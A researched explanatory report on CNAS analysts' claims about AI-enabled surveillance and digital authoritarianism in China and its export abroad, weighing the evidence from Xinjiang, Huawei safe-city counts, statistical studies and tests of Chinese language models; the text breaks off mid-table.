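# CNAS Analysts on AI, Chinese Surveillance and Digital Authoritarianism

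## What CNAS analysts argue

Analysts at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argue that artificial intelligence lets the Chinese Communist Party watch and control people at a scale that human officials could not manage. They also argue that other governments are adopting the same methods, and some of the analysts think AI will make such governments harder to remove. An authoritarian government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people is usually called digital authoritarianism.

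### The think tank and its authors

CNAS is a bipartisan nonprofit that works on national security and defense policy. It takes no institutional positions, so its analysts' arguments are their own. The best-known argument comes from CNAS analyst Paul Scharre. His book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a contest over AI fought with data, computing power, talent and institutions, and covers Chinese surveillance. In May 2023 he restated the part on surveillance in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, titled *The Dangers of the Global Spread of China's Digital Authoritarianism*.

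His colleagues have approached the subject in other ways. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, who directs the think tank's Transatlantic Security Program, studies how dictatorships survive. She and nine others, including Cirillo and Curtis, wrote *The Future of the Digital Order* (2021), which compares China with Russia and the Middle East. Most of the ten worked at CNAS at the time, though Kara Frederick had already left for the Heritage Foundation. Bill Drexel's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) describes a competition between systems of government and argues that China has pushed ahead with AI-enabled authoritarian tools while democracies have built no counterpart. In *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department before joining CNAS, treats surveillance as one of several threats to the United States.

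CNAS is funded by companies, foundations, individuals and governments. Its donor list for the year to September 2024 puts Amazon, Microsoft, Northrop Grumman, the foundation Open Philanthropy and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency in the top band, at $500,000 or more. Google gave at least $250,000. Nvidia, Lockheed Martin, Meta and Taiwan's representative office in Washington each gave at least $100,000. The Quadrivium Foundation supported the 2021 report, and Coefficient Giving supported *Red Lines*. CNAS's stated policy is to keep full control over content, whoever funds it. Many of these donors have a financial or security interest in US policy toward China, but they don't all want the same policy. Nvidia, for example, would like to sell its chips to Chinese customers. *How AI became ‘the autocrat’s new toolkit’*, a published excerpt from Scharre's book, names Palantir and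 Cisco, both on the donor list, among the American firms that have sold AI surveillance technology abroad.

Cirillo and colleagues divide digital authoritarianism into three pillars: information control, surveillance and technology governance. Information control covers censorship, propaganda and other ways of shaping what people can read and say, including, at the extreme, shutting down the internet around an election or protest. Surveillance covers cameras, biometric databases and software that predicts who will cause trouble. Technology governance covers the laws, norms and technical standards that determine how everyone uses a technology, which authoritarian governments try to write in their own favor, both at home and in international bodies. AI plays some part in all three pillars but matters most to surveillance, which is also what the CNAS argument about scale mainly concerns.

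### From a camera to a knock on the door

Scharre's testimony lists the surveillance tools in use in China: cameras, license plate readers, checkpoints where police search phones, "sniffers" that pick up signals from nearby phones and computers, databases of faces, fingerprints, voices and DNA, and police software that tracks people's movements, phone use, electricity use and parcels. These tools are easier to understand in sequence, as an invented resident might encounter them. Chen sells shoes in a large Chinese city and last year signed a petition over unpaid wages.

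On her way to work, Chen passes a few dozen cameras. A sniffer near the subway entrance logs her phone, and a scanner at the gate photographs her face. These devices use little AI. The city had to buy, install and maintain them, and they leave it with a lot of footage that isn't focused on any particular person.

Recognition software identifies the person in the footage. It converts the image of Chen's face into a string of numbers, compares that string with those it has computed from identity photographs, and reports the closest match if the two are similar enough. A clerk with a photo album could do this for one face, but no number of clerks could do it for every passenger at every station, every day.

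The next step is data fusion, which joins records from cameras, phones, checkpoints and files into one profile of a person. Chen's profile now combines her subway trip with her calls, her parcels, her electricity bill and the petition. Software joins the records, but officials must first get the phone company, the power company and several police departments to hand them over in compatible formats, which is slow bureaucratic work that a better algorithm does not do for them.

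Software then checks every profile in the city against a pattern that officials have defined as suspicious, such as several signers of the same petition meeting more than once. It flags Chen and four others, whose phones were in the same apartment block on two evenings, and alerts the local police station. An officer confirms that the woman in the picture is Chen and decides whether to telephone, visit or detain her.

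AI reduces the labor needed for recognizing and flagging, which used to take a watcher for every few people watched. In an NPR interview, *When it comes to the dangers of AI, surveillance poses more risk than anything*, Scharre said that AI puts "electronic eyeballs" behind China's 500 million cameras. *The Digital Dictators: How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, a March 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, uses the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, to show how much labor this saves. The Stasi had almost 100,000 regular employees and at least half a million informants in a country of about 16 million, or by some accounts one spy for every 66 citizens. Few dictatorships came close to that ratio, and in Iraq under Saddam Hussein it was 1 to 5,090. China would need some 21 million people to match the East German ratio. This calculation underlies Remler's remark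 that surveillance with AI lets the Party control the whole population to a degree that "no human bureaucracy could match."

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that nobody has to pay a software program to read people's messages. That saving is real but easy to overstate, because somebody still has to pay for the cameras and deal with the alerts. Automated flagging moves the staff shortage from the people who monitor residents to the officers who follow up on alerts. If the software in Chen's city of ten million wrongly flags one resident in a thousand each month, the police get 10,000 false alerts a month, and they must either have officers check them or act without checking.

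Kendall-Taylor and her coauthors point out that people who assume the state is watching change their behavior without any visit from the police. Scharre told NPR that Chinese cities leave their cameras visible because the Party wants people to remember that it can see them. The sight of cameras on a lamppost can deter someone from signing a petition even if half of them are broken.

Scharre concedes that the real systems fall short of this sequence. He told the commission that many of them are "fragmented and imperfect." But he notes that China's internet controls were also poor twenty years earlier, when plenty of people thought they could never work, and that the Party now has extraordinary control over what people in China read. This is a fair warning against assuming that present faults will last, but it does not show how good the surveillance systems are now. They also may not improve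 in the same way, because blocking a website is a narrower job than working out which of ten million people is about to organize a strike.

### The same tools in democracies

Almost everything in Chen's story could also happen in a democracy. Scharre cites a count by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace showing that 51 percent of advanced democracies use AI surveillance, and border officers scanned his face when he landed at Dulles airport outside Washington. He argues that democracies and dictatorships differ in who can stop the government from misusing the technology.

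Scharre describes the Dulles case in detail. A screen at the checkpoint showed that the border agency keeps US citizens' information for twelve hours and that of certain foreigners for fourteen days. Elected representatives wrote the laws that govern the agency. Scharre already knew about the scanners from the *Washington Post*. A traveler who thinks the agency is breaking the law can sue it before an independent judge, as the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups have done with many federal agencies. Several American cities and states have banned or limited police use of face recognition after public campaigns.

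Chen cannot vote out the officials who chose the pattern, read an honest newspaper account of it or take the police to an independent court. China has laws on data, cybersecurity and AI, but Scharre's testimony describes them as "rule by law," meaning that the Party uses the law to govern others but stands above it. Under the "rule of law," the Party would be bound too.

This is a sound way to draw the line, but it makes the safety of the technology depend entirely on the institutions around it. A democracy that buys surveillance cameras will still have them if it later loses its independent courts. Kendall-Taylor and her coauthors raise the same worry about fragile democracies, where they report that digital tools are associated with a higher risk of backsliding. Scharre admits that democracies have checks on surveillance but no agreed model of how the police should use face recognition,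 so a government looking for a model finds only China's. Drexel made the same complaint two years later.

### Does AI keep a regime in power?

Scharre's strongest claim is that AI-enabled repression, the part of digital authoritarianism that depends on AI, not only hurts the people subjected to it but "further entrenches the system of repression itself" by making it harder for people to rise up and defend their freedoms. Popular uprising is the remaining check on a government that courts, elections and newspapers cannot restrain. Scharre presents this entrenchment as a risk and does not say that it has already happened.

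Scharre states the claim briefly, and Kendall-Taylor and her coauthors supply most of the reasoning. Coups were once the main danger to dictators. Between 1946 and 2000, they brought down about a third of the 198 authoritarian regimes that fell, while protests brought down about 16 percent. From 2001 to 2017, coups accounted for around 9 percent and protests for 23 percent. A protest has to start with a few people who find one another and plan, and software might flag Chen and the other four signers at that stage. If the police can pick out those five, they don't have to arrest everyone who signed. Indiscriminate repression tends to anger bystanders and can turn members of the elite against the regime, so a government that can target its repression accurately takes less risk each time it uses force.

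This claim is plausible, but it is separate from the one about scale. A government could watch ten times as many people per officer and still fall because of a lost war or a split among its leaders. Data are needed to determine whether surveillance prolongs a regime.

The data that Kendall-Taylor and her coauthors used are in a working paper from the same month, *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (2020), by Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright. It covers the world's dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, leaving out very small countries and states that had lost most of their territory in civil wars. To measure digital repression the three political scientists combined six ratings by country experts:

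- how far the government censors political posts on social media
- how closely it monitors political content there
- how often it shuts social media down
- how often it shuts down the internet
- how often it blocks websites for political reasons
- how widely people use social media that the government controls

No item in the index covers cameras, face recognition or data fusion, so a government could install face scanners widely without changing its score. The study is therefore evidence about online censorship and monitoring, and it bears on AI-enabled repression only by analogy. The index also correlates only weakly with outside records of internet shutdowns and filtering (0.17 to 0.25). The authors suggest that this is partly because some of those records count local shutdowns, while the experts were judging whole countries.

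The study found fairly clear evidence that a rise in digital repression one year went with less protest the next. It compared each regime with itself over time and adjusted for population, the leader's years in office, the government's technical capacity and a few other factors. A one-point rise on the digital repression index, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of any protest in a year by about 4 to 6 percentage points, a modest effect given the baseline of 58 percent. The effect was weaker in the later years than in the early 2000s, although it grew on a second measure, based on the number of protests. Digital repression did not replace violence, since torture and political killings also tended to rise in years when it rose. This fits the idea that better information helps a regime choose its victims.

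The evidence that digital repression entrenches regimes by helping them survive is weak. Across regimes, a digital repression score one point higher was associated with a chance of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower in a given year, against a baseline of just under 4 percent. That would be a large effect if it held up, but it lost statistical significance under two other standard methods. When Frantz and colleagues compared each regime with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. The sample contains only 41 collapses, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Still, their abstract calls the finding small and statistically insignificant, while the *Foreign Affairs* article told a much wider audience that digital autocracies "have grown far more durable." The article based this claim on a comparison of averages, in which the 37 of 91 dictatorships that collapsed had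 scored lower on digital repression than those that survived.

Averages like these can mislead. A rich, well-organized regime may have both good censors and other things that keep it in power, so the censors may contribute little to its survival. Experts who know that a regime survived may remember it as more controlling than it was. Comparing a regime with itself over time controls for fixed differences, such as geography or colonial history, but not for other changes that coincide with new censorship. The authors' own example, Cambodia, has this last problem. The government responded to protests after the 2013 election by closing internet cafés, setting up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the web and taking broad powers over telecommunications firms. Anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017, but the government was also putting protests down with brute force during that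 period, and the figures don't show how much of the decline was due to each.

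## Surveillance systems observed in China and sold abroad

### Xinjiang

Xinjiang, in northwest China, offers the fullest evidence of what happens to people after a surveillance system flags them. It is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim Turkic people. Scharre calls it the most extreme case of China's digital authoritarianism, but neither his testimony nor the published excerpt from *Four Battlegrounds* reports anything he saw there himself. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) quotes him describing urban light poles "bristling with cameras", which any visitor to a Chinese city could notice. He also met Chinese lawyers who were debating a privacy law. A visitor can't see what the police do with the footage, and Scharre relies mainly on newspapers, think tanks and academics for that.

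Police had watched the Uyghurs for years before the new systems arrived. The older methods took huge amounts of manual labor, according to an excerpt from the book *Surveillance State* published by Macmillan, and local authorities wanted a network of digital sensors to make the job easier. The new effort centered on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system that combines records about people and flags some of them for investigation.

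Human Rights Watch obtained the phone app that officials use with the IJOP and reverse engineered it with help from a Berlin security firm. Its report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), describes the personal details officials entered, including blood type, height and car color. The platform also drew on checkpoints, electricity use and the movements of phones, identity cards and vehicles. It flagged people for officers to investigate if they used too much electricity or a phone registered to somebody else. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and treated avoiding the front door as a warning sign.

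Most of these triggers are simple rules. Comparing a phone's user with its registered owner requires a good database and hardly any AI, and officers collected much of the data by hand during home visits. The IJOP is therefore better evidence for Scharre's claim about joining records than for his claim about machines replacing human watchers.

The China Cables, leaked internal papers that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, include a bulletin on people the IJOP flagged in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. The system produced 24,412 names. Officials sent 15,683 of these people to "education and training," the official term for the camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention. Faced with thousands of alerts to check, the police locked up about two in three of the people named.

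The Xinjiang Police Files, which a hacker took from police computers and several news organizations published in 2022, added photographs of more than 2,800 detainees and orders to shoot anyone who tried to escape. As many as a million and a half Uyghurs, Kazakhs and Hui have disappeared into camps and associated factories, according to the bookseller Red Emma's in its summary of a book by Darren Byler, who interviewed detainees and camp workers. A review published by the Council on Foreign Relations credits the journalist Geoffrey Cain with showing that the surveillance and the repression grew together haphazardly, with no mastermind planning them.

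Scharre's testimony calls the campaign "genocide," as the US government has done since January 2021. In August 2022, the UN human rights office found serious human rights violations and concluded that the detentions "may constitute international crimes, in particular crimes against humanity." Its assessment did not use the word genocide, which in law requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part. The Chinese government rejected the assessment as disinformation and said that the camps were vocational training centers, set up to counter terrorism, whose students had all graduated by the end of 2019. That description is hard to reconcile with a weekly police bulletin that counted the people sent to the camps.

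### The rest of China

Scharre told the US-China commission in 2023 that over half of the world's one billion surveillance cameras are in China. His footnote cites a December 2019 *Wall Street Journal* article, whose headline described a world with a billion cameras as "just around the corner." The billion was a forecast for 2021 by IHS Markit, a market research firm. Scharre's testimony presented it as a current fact, while NPR added "according to one estimate" when it introduced its interview with him. The forecast may well have come true, but an article from 2019 can't confirm that.

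*Tyranny of City Brain* (Liyanage, 2024) gives a much smaller number, citing a 2017 Chinese magazine article that put Skynet, a national system for recognizing vehicles and pedestrians, at 20 million cameras, or 4 percent of 500 million. The two figures are some years apart and probably also cover different things. A market forecast includes cameras in shops and office lobbies, and if a shop's camera only records to a device on the premises, the police can't use the footage until somebody collects it. So it would be an exaggeration to say that AI analyzes footage from all 500 million cameras.

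The testimony also lists a national "social credit system" made up of databases, scores and blacklists that serve "social and political control." This is more careful than the popular story that every citizen has a score, but it still makes the system sound more unified and political than specialists have found it to be. Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, explained in *China's Social Credit Score: Untangling Myth from Reality* (2022) that there is no national score for individuals. Much of the system consists of compliance records on companies. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents, with modest effects. The courts' blacklist has more force, since it can bar people who have not complied with a judgment from planes and fast trains. It is also open to abuse. The journalist Liu Hu, for example, could not buy a plane ticket after losing a defamation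 case. Very little of this depends on AI. Even so, *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), the final report of a CNAS project on Chinese technology abroad, warns that smart cities can enable "Orwellian social credit scoring."

Scharre's concession that many Chinese systems are fragmented has held up better than the camera count. Chinese police chiefs have long been working on the problem. *Smart policing with Chinese characters*, a newsletter by netaskari, dates a major push to 2017, when the "notoriously fragmented" provincial bureaus were under pressure to digitize and pool their records. In November 2026, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, a RAND study by Mei and Jake Rinaldi, found the bureaucracy still fragmented. Xi Jinping has centralized political authority over internal security without unifying the agencies responsible for it. The study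 describes AI as a workaround meant to give the leadership a better view of those agencies without restructuring them.

RAND's researchers warn that this may create new vulnerabilities while trying to remove old ones. Inaccurate data could be one. A platform in Beijing can only display what a county police station enters, and a station that superiors judge by its figures has a reason to enter flattering ones. Better software would not fix that, and could even make bad information look more reliable than it did on paper. This is a problem for Scharre's comparison with internet censorship, which suggests that the Party will improve its surveillance as it improved its controls on the web.

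Chinese companies and institutes are promising much more than linked records. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for software that flags an incident as it starts to develop, warns the police, and learns from footage of incidents it missed. Over the preceding year, institutions across China had proposed variations on the idea, using AI models to analyze data from street cameras, satellites, noise sensors, social media posts and social services reports. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) reports that firms at a police equipment fair in Beijing in June 2026 showed cameras that they said could measure a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation." Patents and sales pitches may describe technology that does not work.

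*Turning ghosts into humans* (Clarke, 2021) describes a police test in which a man was strapped by his wrists and ankles into a "tiger chair" while software analyzed his face for signs of a "negative mindset." Psychologists have long disputed whether a face reveals that much, but inaccurate software can still do harm if an interrogator believes its results.

*AI-empowered safety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8 percent in 2025 and names AI as a main cause. A national total for one year isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from other changes, including changes in how the police record crime.

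Demand for surveillance is also growing. A law on "ethnic unity," in force since the summer of 2026, makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents from instilling ideas "not conducive to" unity. Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could realistically supply the labor to enforce such a broad law. This extends the CNAS argument about scale to what families say at home. It explains why officials would want to use AI, but not whether their current systems can do the job.

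### CloudWalk in Zimbabwe

The excerpt from Scharre's book gives Zimbabwe as its first example of how China sells its methods abroad. In 2018 Zimbabwe's government signed a partnership with CloudWalk, a Chinese face recognition company, to create a national database of faces and set up surveillance systems at airports, railways and bus stations. Christopher Mutsvangwa, a former Zimbabwean ambassador to China, looked forward to people paying for groceries by scanning their faces.

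Zimbabwe also agreed to let CloudWalk send data on millions of faces back to China. Face recognition software trained mostly on East Asian faces tends to make more mistakes with African ones. CloudWalk's chief executive, Yao Zhiqiang, said that the two kinds of faces differ in bone structure as well as color and call for quite different technology. The company could use the Zimbabwean data to improve its product and sell it across Africa. Scharre therefore considered the data worth more than the money in the deal.

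It is much less clear what CloudWalk built. Scharre's account relies on reports from 2018 and 2019, including one in the Chinese state-run *Global Times* and another in Zimbabwe's *Herald*. They describe an agreement and the hopes of the officials who made it. Scharre's testimony, five years after the signing, gives no figures for cameras installed or face images sent. The deal shows what CloudWalk wanted and what Zimbabwe's government was prepared to give away, but it does not establish that CloudWalk's technology has scanned anyone in Harare.

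Some Chinese surveillance contracts abroad fall through. During Xi's visit to Manila in 2018, China and the Philippines signed a $400 million plan for Huawei to build a network of 12,000 cameras, with a loan from a Chinese state bank. Philippine legislators objected on privacy and security grounds, and the government scrapped the project in 2022, Chilukuri and Scanlon report.

### Counting the exports

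Scharre told the commission that at least 80 countries have adopted Chinese police and surveillance technology, a figure from a 2019 paper by the political scientist Sheena Greitens. Greitens (2020) later compared other counts and concluded that the debate may have underestimated the spread. The totals vary a good deal depending on what each researcher was looking for.

| Who counted | What they counted | Countries |
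|---|---|---|
| Freedom House, 2018 | Adopters of Chinese surveillance technology | 18 |
| Australian Strategic Policy Institute, April 2019 | Countries with Chinese surveillance technology | 43 |
| Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), late 2019 | Countries with Huawei safe city agreements | 52 |
| Carnegie Endowment index, 2019 | Countries where Chinese firms supply AI surveillance | 63 |
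| Greitens, 2019 | Users of Chinese surveillance and police technology | 80 |
| Huawei, 2018 annual report | Countries with its safe city products | over 100 |

Huawei's "safe city" is a package of cameras, networks and analysis software for city governments and police. According to the Atlantic Council, the model comes from China, where it is called *ping'an chengshi*, and depends on combining data from many sources. Huawei says it has sold the package to more than 700 cities, but CSIS found only 73 agreements, according to *China-Technology Exports*, a summary by the Indian research center CCAS. Huawei has an incentive to report a high number, so some of the other 600 or so may amount to a few cameras, though others may be real projects that never made the news.

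The counts are also less independent than they look. CSIS explains in *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"* that it drew on Carnegie's index, the Australian institute's data and Huawei's own promotional material. The counts are old, too. In October 2025, Chilukuri and Scanlon still gave over 80 countries and more than 700 cities, the same numbers that were circulating in 2019.

The CNAS analysts also report that Freedom House rates 71 percent of the countries that buy Huawei's package as only partly free or not free, and they call it unsurprising that illiberal regimes are the most likely buyers. In 2019, Freedom House gave about 56 percent of all countries one of those two ratings. The gap may simply reflect Huawei selling where customers want low prices, since CSIS found that 71 percent of the agreements were with middle-income countries, which are less often free than rich ones.

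None of these totals measures repression. A signed contract may never produce a system, as happened in the Philippines, and a working system may be used for ordinary policing, such as catching car thieves. Carnegie's index records whether a country uses AI surveillance but does not separate lawful uses from abusive ones. It lists such technology in only 37 percent of closed autocracies, a smaller share than among advanced democracies, because rich countries can afford more equipment. Using the index to measure repression would therefore make advanced democracies look more repressive than closed autocracies.

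Showing that a technology was used for repression requires evidence of what officials did with it. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, Gagliardone (2020) distinguishes worries about Chinese projects that rest on real cases of abuse from those that rest on assumptions. In the best-known case, which Scharre cites, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped the governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. In Uganda, the technicians reportedly helped police get into the encrypted messages of Bobi Wine, a singer who had become an opposition leader. That is serious repression, but it had little to do with face recognition, because the police needed skilled people willing to break into a phone and Huawei had some nearby.

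### Sellers and buyers

Scharre gives evidence both that China pushes its methods on other countries and that those countries ask for them. The Chinese government subsidizes digital projects abroad with loans. Jevans Nyabiage reports in the South China Morning Post that Chinese credit lines pay for cameras and command centers in Africa, where Nigeria is the largest market. China also trains foreign officials. It invited some to a two-week seminar on managing cyberspace in 2017, and an academy in southern China has taught more than 400 officials from Southeast Asia subjects such as how to "guide public opinion" online. China's internal security agencies also conduct their own diplomacy, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a significant tool that discussions of Chinese security policy have generally overlooked.

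Scharre thinks China's export of laws matters more than its export of cameras. He notes that restrictive media and cybersecurity laws in Tanzania, Uganda and Vietnam "closely followed Chinese engagement." The timing suggests Chinese influence, though a government that already meant to restrict the internet would have had good reason to ask China for advice. He also quotes the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, who thinks China is acting more to keep its own leaders secure than to carry out a grand plan to spread autocracy.

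The buyers also have their own plans. The Jamestown Foundation's *Tracking the Digital Component of the BRI in Central Asia, Part One* reports that Uzbekistan's leaders treated Huawei's safe city as an integral part of their country's transformation. Brazilian legislators returned from a trip to China eager for face recognition cameras, and Singapore sought bids for 110,000 cameras on its lampposts. Scharre acknowledges this, writing that China "is not foisting their model on an unwilling world," and he puts companies' pursuit of profit and the demand for surveillance first among the causes of its spread.

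Kenya is an example of such a sale to a country with competitive elections. Huawei and Safaricom, the main Kenyan telephone company, began installing 1,800 cameras in Nairobi in 2014 and linked them to police command centers. CNAS's *Countering the Digital Silk Road: Kenya* (2025) draws on a week of interviews in the country with officials, journalists, companies and activists. Kenyan technology experts told the researchers that Kenya seeks Western products first and turns to China when those are too expensive or too hard to get. Huawei could offer the cameras, network, software and financing together.

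Huawei claimed that its surveillance system in Kenya had cut crime by nearly half in 2015 in the areas it covered. But Chilukuri and Scanlon point out that the National Police Service reported a much smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. The cameras may still be useful for tracking dissidents, because following one known activist around a city is much easier than preventing thousands of robberies by strangers. The Kenya study's nine recommendations cover winning business for American firms, improving cybersecurity and cleaning up procurement, but not what the police may do with the cameras.

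China's share of the blame is also hard to isolate because the technology comes from companies in several countries. IBM developed the idea of the smart city and promoted it in China in 2009. The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group took an interest and later built a data platform for Hangzhou that police now use to round up Uyghurs in Xinjiang, according to Commonweal. In São Paulo, Chilukuri and Scanlon visited a surveillance company whose cameras combine Chinese hardware with American chips and American-sourced AI software. The city's police use face recognition from the French manufacturer Thales.

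By 2026, buyers had spread well beyond the countries in the early counts. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) write in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI served mainly a few repressive states in 2021 and has since spread because falling costs put it within reach of governments with little money or expertise. The claim about 2021 is doubtful, since Feldstein's own 2019 index had already found AI surveillance in 75 countries. The point about cost is stronger. A police force that can run a capable model cheaply needs less help from Huawei, or anyone else, to search the messages and bank records it already holds. Technology has helped protesters too. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young people organizing by smartphone drove their leaders from office.

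## Statistical studies of surveillance and tests of language models

### Face recognition and unrest

The index that Frantz and colleagues used left out cameras and face recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested those tools directly by matching Chinese police purchases of face recognition with records of local unrest.

The four economists took data on 9,267 unrest events in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. Their data on purchases came from the finance ministry's records of almost three million government contracts. Police and other security agencies had signed 28,023 of these with companies that make face recognition software. The economists compared prefectures, the level of government below the province, quarter by quarter.

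Police bought more face recognition after unrest. When a prefecture had about 18 more unrest events than usual in a quarter (one standard deviation), its police signed roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new ones worked at desks instead of on patrol. This supports the CNAS claim that AI saves labor, although departments may also have hired less because spending heavily on software left them less money for salaries.

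It is harder to work out whether the software then reduces unrest. Police buy it where there is unrest, so a simple comparison would make face recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people turn out and which police can't control. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures, such as thunder and visibility, for combinations that predicted unrest in a prefecture, especially on days when unrest also occurred elsewhere in China. The economists could then test whether the same weather that favored unrest led to less of it where police already had more face recognition.

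When police had one standard deviation more AI, the effect of favorable weather on unrest was smaller by about a quarter, and when they had both more AI and more cameras, it was smaller by about half. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect better-run cities buying more AI.

Unlike the weather, police purchases of face recognition are not random, and a prefecture that makes them may also be paying more informants or detaining more organizers. The result held when the economists adjusted for police hiring and past unrest, which rules out some of these explanations but not all. The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest version it just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, though it meets that standard once they adjust for population. In average weather, having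 more police AI was associated with almost no reduction in unrest. The benefit appeared only when the weather favored unrest, which is when police would most want it.

The data on unrest also cover more than protests, which made up only about a quarter of the events. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, a category that includes political dissent. A prefecture that got better at keeping such events out of the news would look calmer in the data. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors mostly leave reports of local unrest alone, and they found similar results for all three kinds of event.

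They write in their abstract that AI innovation "entrenches the regime," but add in a footnote that they don't think China's stability comes mainly from AI. The footnote is closer to what they measured. Scharre's claim about entrenchment also requires evidence that less unrest makes a regime last longer, which neither this study nor the one by Frantz and colleagues establishes.

### Police data and Chinese AI companies

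In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2023 podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, Scharre rejects the common argument that China is bound to win at AI because it has more data, with more people than the United States and fewer limits on watching them. If that argument were true, surveillance would strengthen China's technology as well as its police. Scharre argues that it is a company's number of users that matters, and American companies have users all over the world. He put Facebook and YouTube at over 2 billion users each in 2023 and WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, at 1.2 billion. Apart from TikTok, Chinese apps had struggled abroad.

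Beijing also limits what Chinese companies can do with consumer data, partly because of a series of scandals and partly, Scharre says, because the Party doesn't want anyone else to have its spying powers. He adds that data are much less interchangeable than oil. Pictures of Chinese faces do little to help software recognize non-Chinese faces, which is why CloudWalk wanted data from Zimbabwe, and they don't help train software to fly a fighter jet.

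*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) tested whether police data help the companies that use them. A company that wins a police contract may gain access to street video, and sometimes to labeled photographs, that it could not get elsewhere. The study compared 387 companies whose first police contract came from a prefecture with many cameras per person with 532 whose first came from a prefecture with few. Over three years, the contracts from camera-rich prefectures led to about two more commercial products per company (a 20 percent rise from the level before the contract) and about three more products for government customers (a 52 percent rise).

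Since all these companies had won police contracts, the money and connections that come with one can't easily explain the gap. The two groups had also developed similarly beforehand. But the contracts don't record the data a company received, so the number of cameras is only a stand-in for it. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality, and the software that sorted them by type of customer was right only about 72 percent of the time.

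This is a real data advantage, but Scharre can still be right. Software that follows a suspect across a city does nearly the same job as software that follows a shopper around a store, so the data carry over. The study compares Chinese companies with one another, not with American ones, and covers only face recognition. Chinese companies have done very well in that field, holding the top four places for accuracy in a US government ranking that Beraja and colleagues cite in their work on unrest. Police contracts signed after unrest also made companies 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than other government contracts did, a large effect given how few of these companies export. Surveillance at home therefore seems to help Chinese companies sell surveillance abroad.

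Scharre's point about Beijing's restrictions applies more to a company that sells games than to one that sells to the police, because a police contract can give it access to data the state keeps for itself. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then premier, said that government agencies controlled 80 percent of the data in China.

There is little sign that surveillance data have given China a lead in language models. Remler estimated in June 2026 that Chinese models had been 3 to 12 months behind the best American ones over the previous two years, and that they kept up by training on the American models' output. American limits on chip sales also hold Chinese developers back, so the lag doesn't prove that the data are useless, but it isn't obvious how street video would help a language model learn to write.

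### Generative AI and propaganda

In February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of CNAS warned that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, could bring China and Russia a "historic breakthrough in brainwashing." Their commentary in The Hill, *Generative AI could be an authoritarian breakthrough in brainwashing*, argued that Western debate wrongly focused on fake posts aimed at Americans, when Beijing and Moscow direct far more propaganda at their own populations. Democracies have plenty of technologists working to expose manipulation, but an autocrat can use the whole state to make it effective. In 2019, Xi Jinping had already ordered officials to use AI to "comprehensively increase" the Party's power to mold public opinion.

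Drexel and Withers also expected the tools to be easy to get. A model costs a great deal to build but very little to copy, so China could steal one or use one that an American company had given away. They hoped that the American lead would at least give democracies some time, but it gave them less than the two had wanted. By mid-2026, Remler counted at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Drexel and Withers were right that autocrats would have the technology, but that doesn't settle whether it brainwashes anyone.

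Chinese officials are certainly using AI to monitor and censor what people post online. Remler cites leaked files from a server linked to the Chinese internet company Baidu, which include prompts for a model to sort posts into 38 categories for monitoring public opinion. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that AI now does much of the online censorship and that large technology companies sell censorship tools to smaller ones. The state is also paying for models that can read Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, languages that most commercial models don't handle well enough for censorship.

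The evidence on propaganda mostly concerns people outside mainland China, whereas Drexel and Withers forecast what autocrats would do to their own citizens. Internal documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company, describe a system built on a DeepSeek model that profiles people and runs fake personas in Hong Kong and Taiwan. In February 2026, OpenAI reported banning an account linked to Chinese law enforcement that had tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Remler reports both cases as signs of a growing threat. They show intent, but not that the propaganda persuaded anybody.

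### What Chinese models will say

Remler's strongest evidence about the models comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing office. CAISI asked several models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in Mandarin and English, and measured how much of the Party's line appeared in the answers. It ran the models on its own computers, so a filter on a Chinese website could not have affected the scores.

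| Model | Party talking points in answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic models | 1.4 to 3.6 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.3 percent in Chinese, 0.9 percent in English |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, an update four months later | 25.7 percent in Chinese, 15.9 percent in English |
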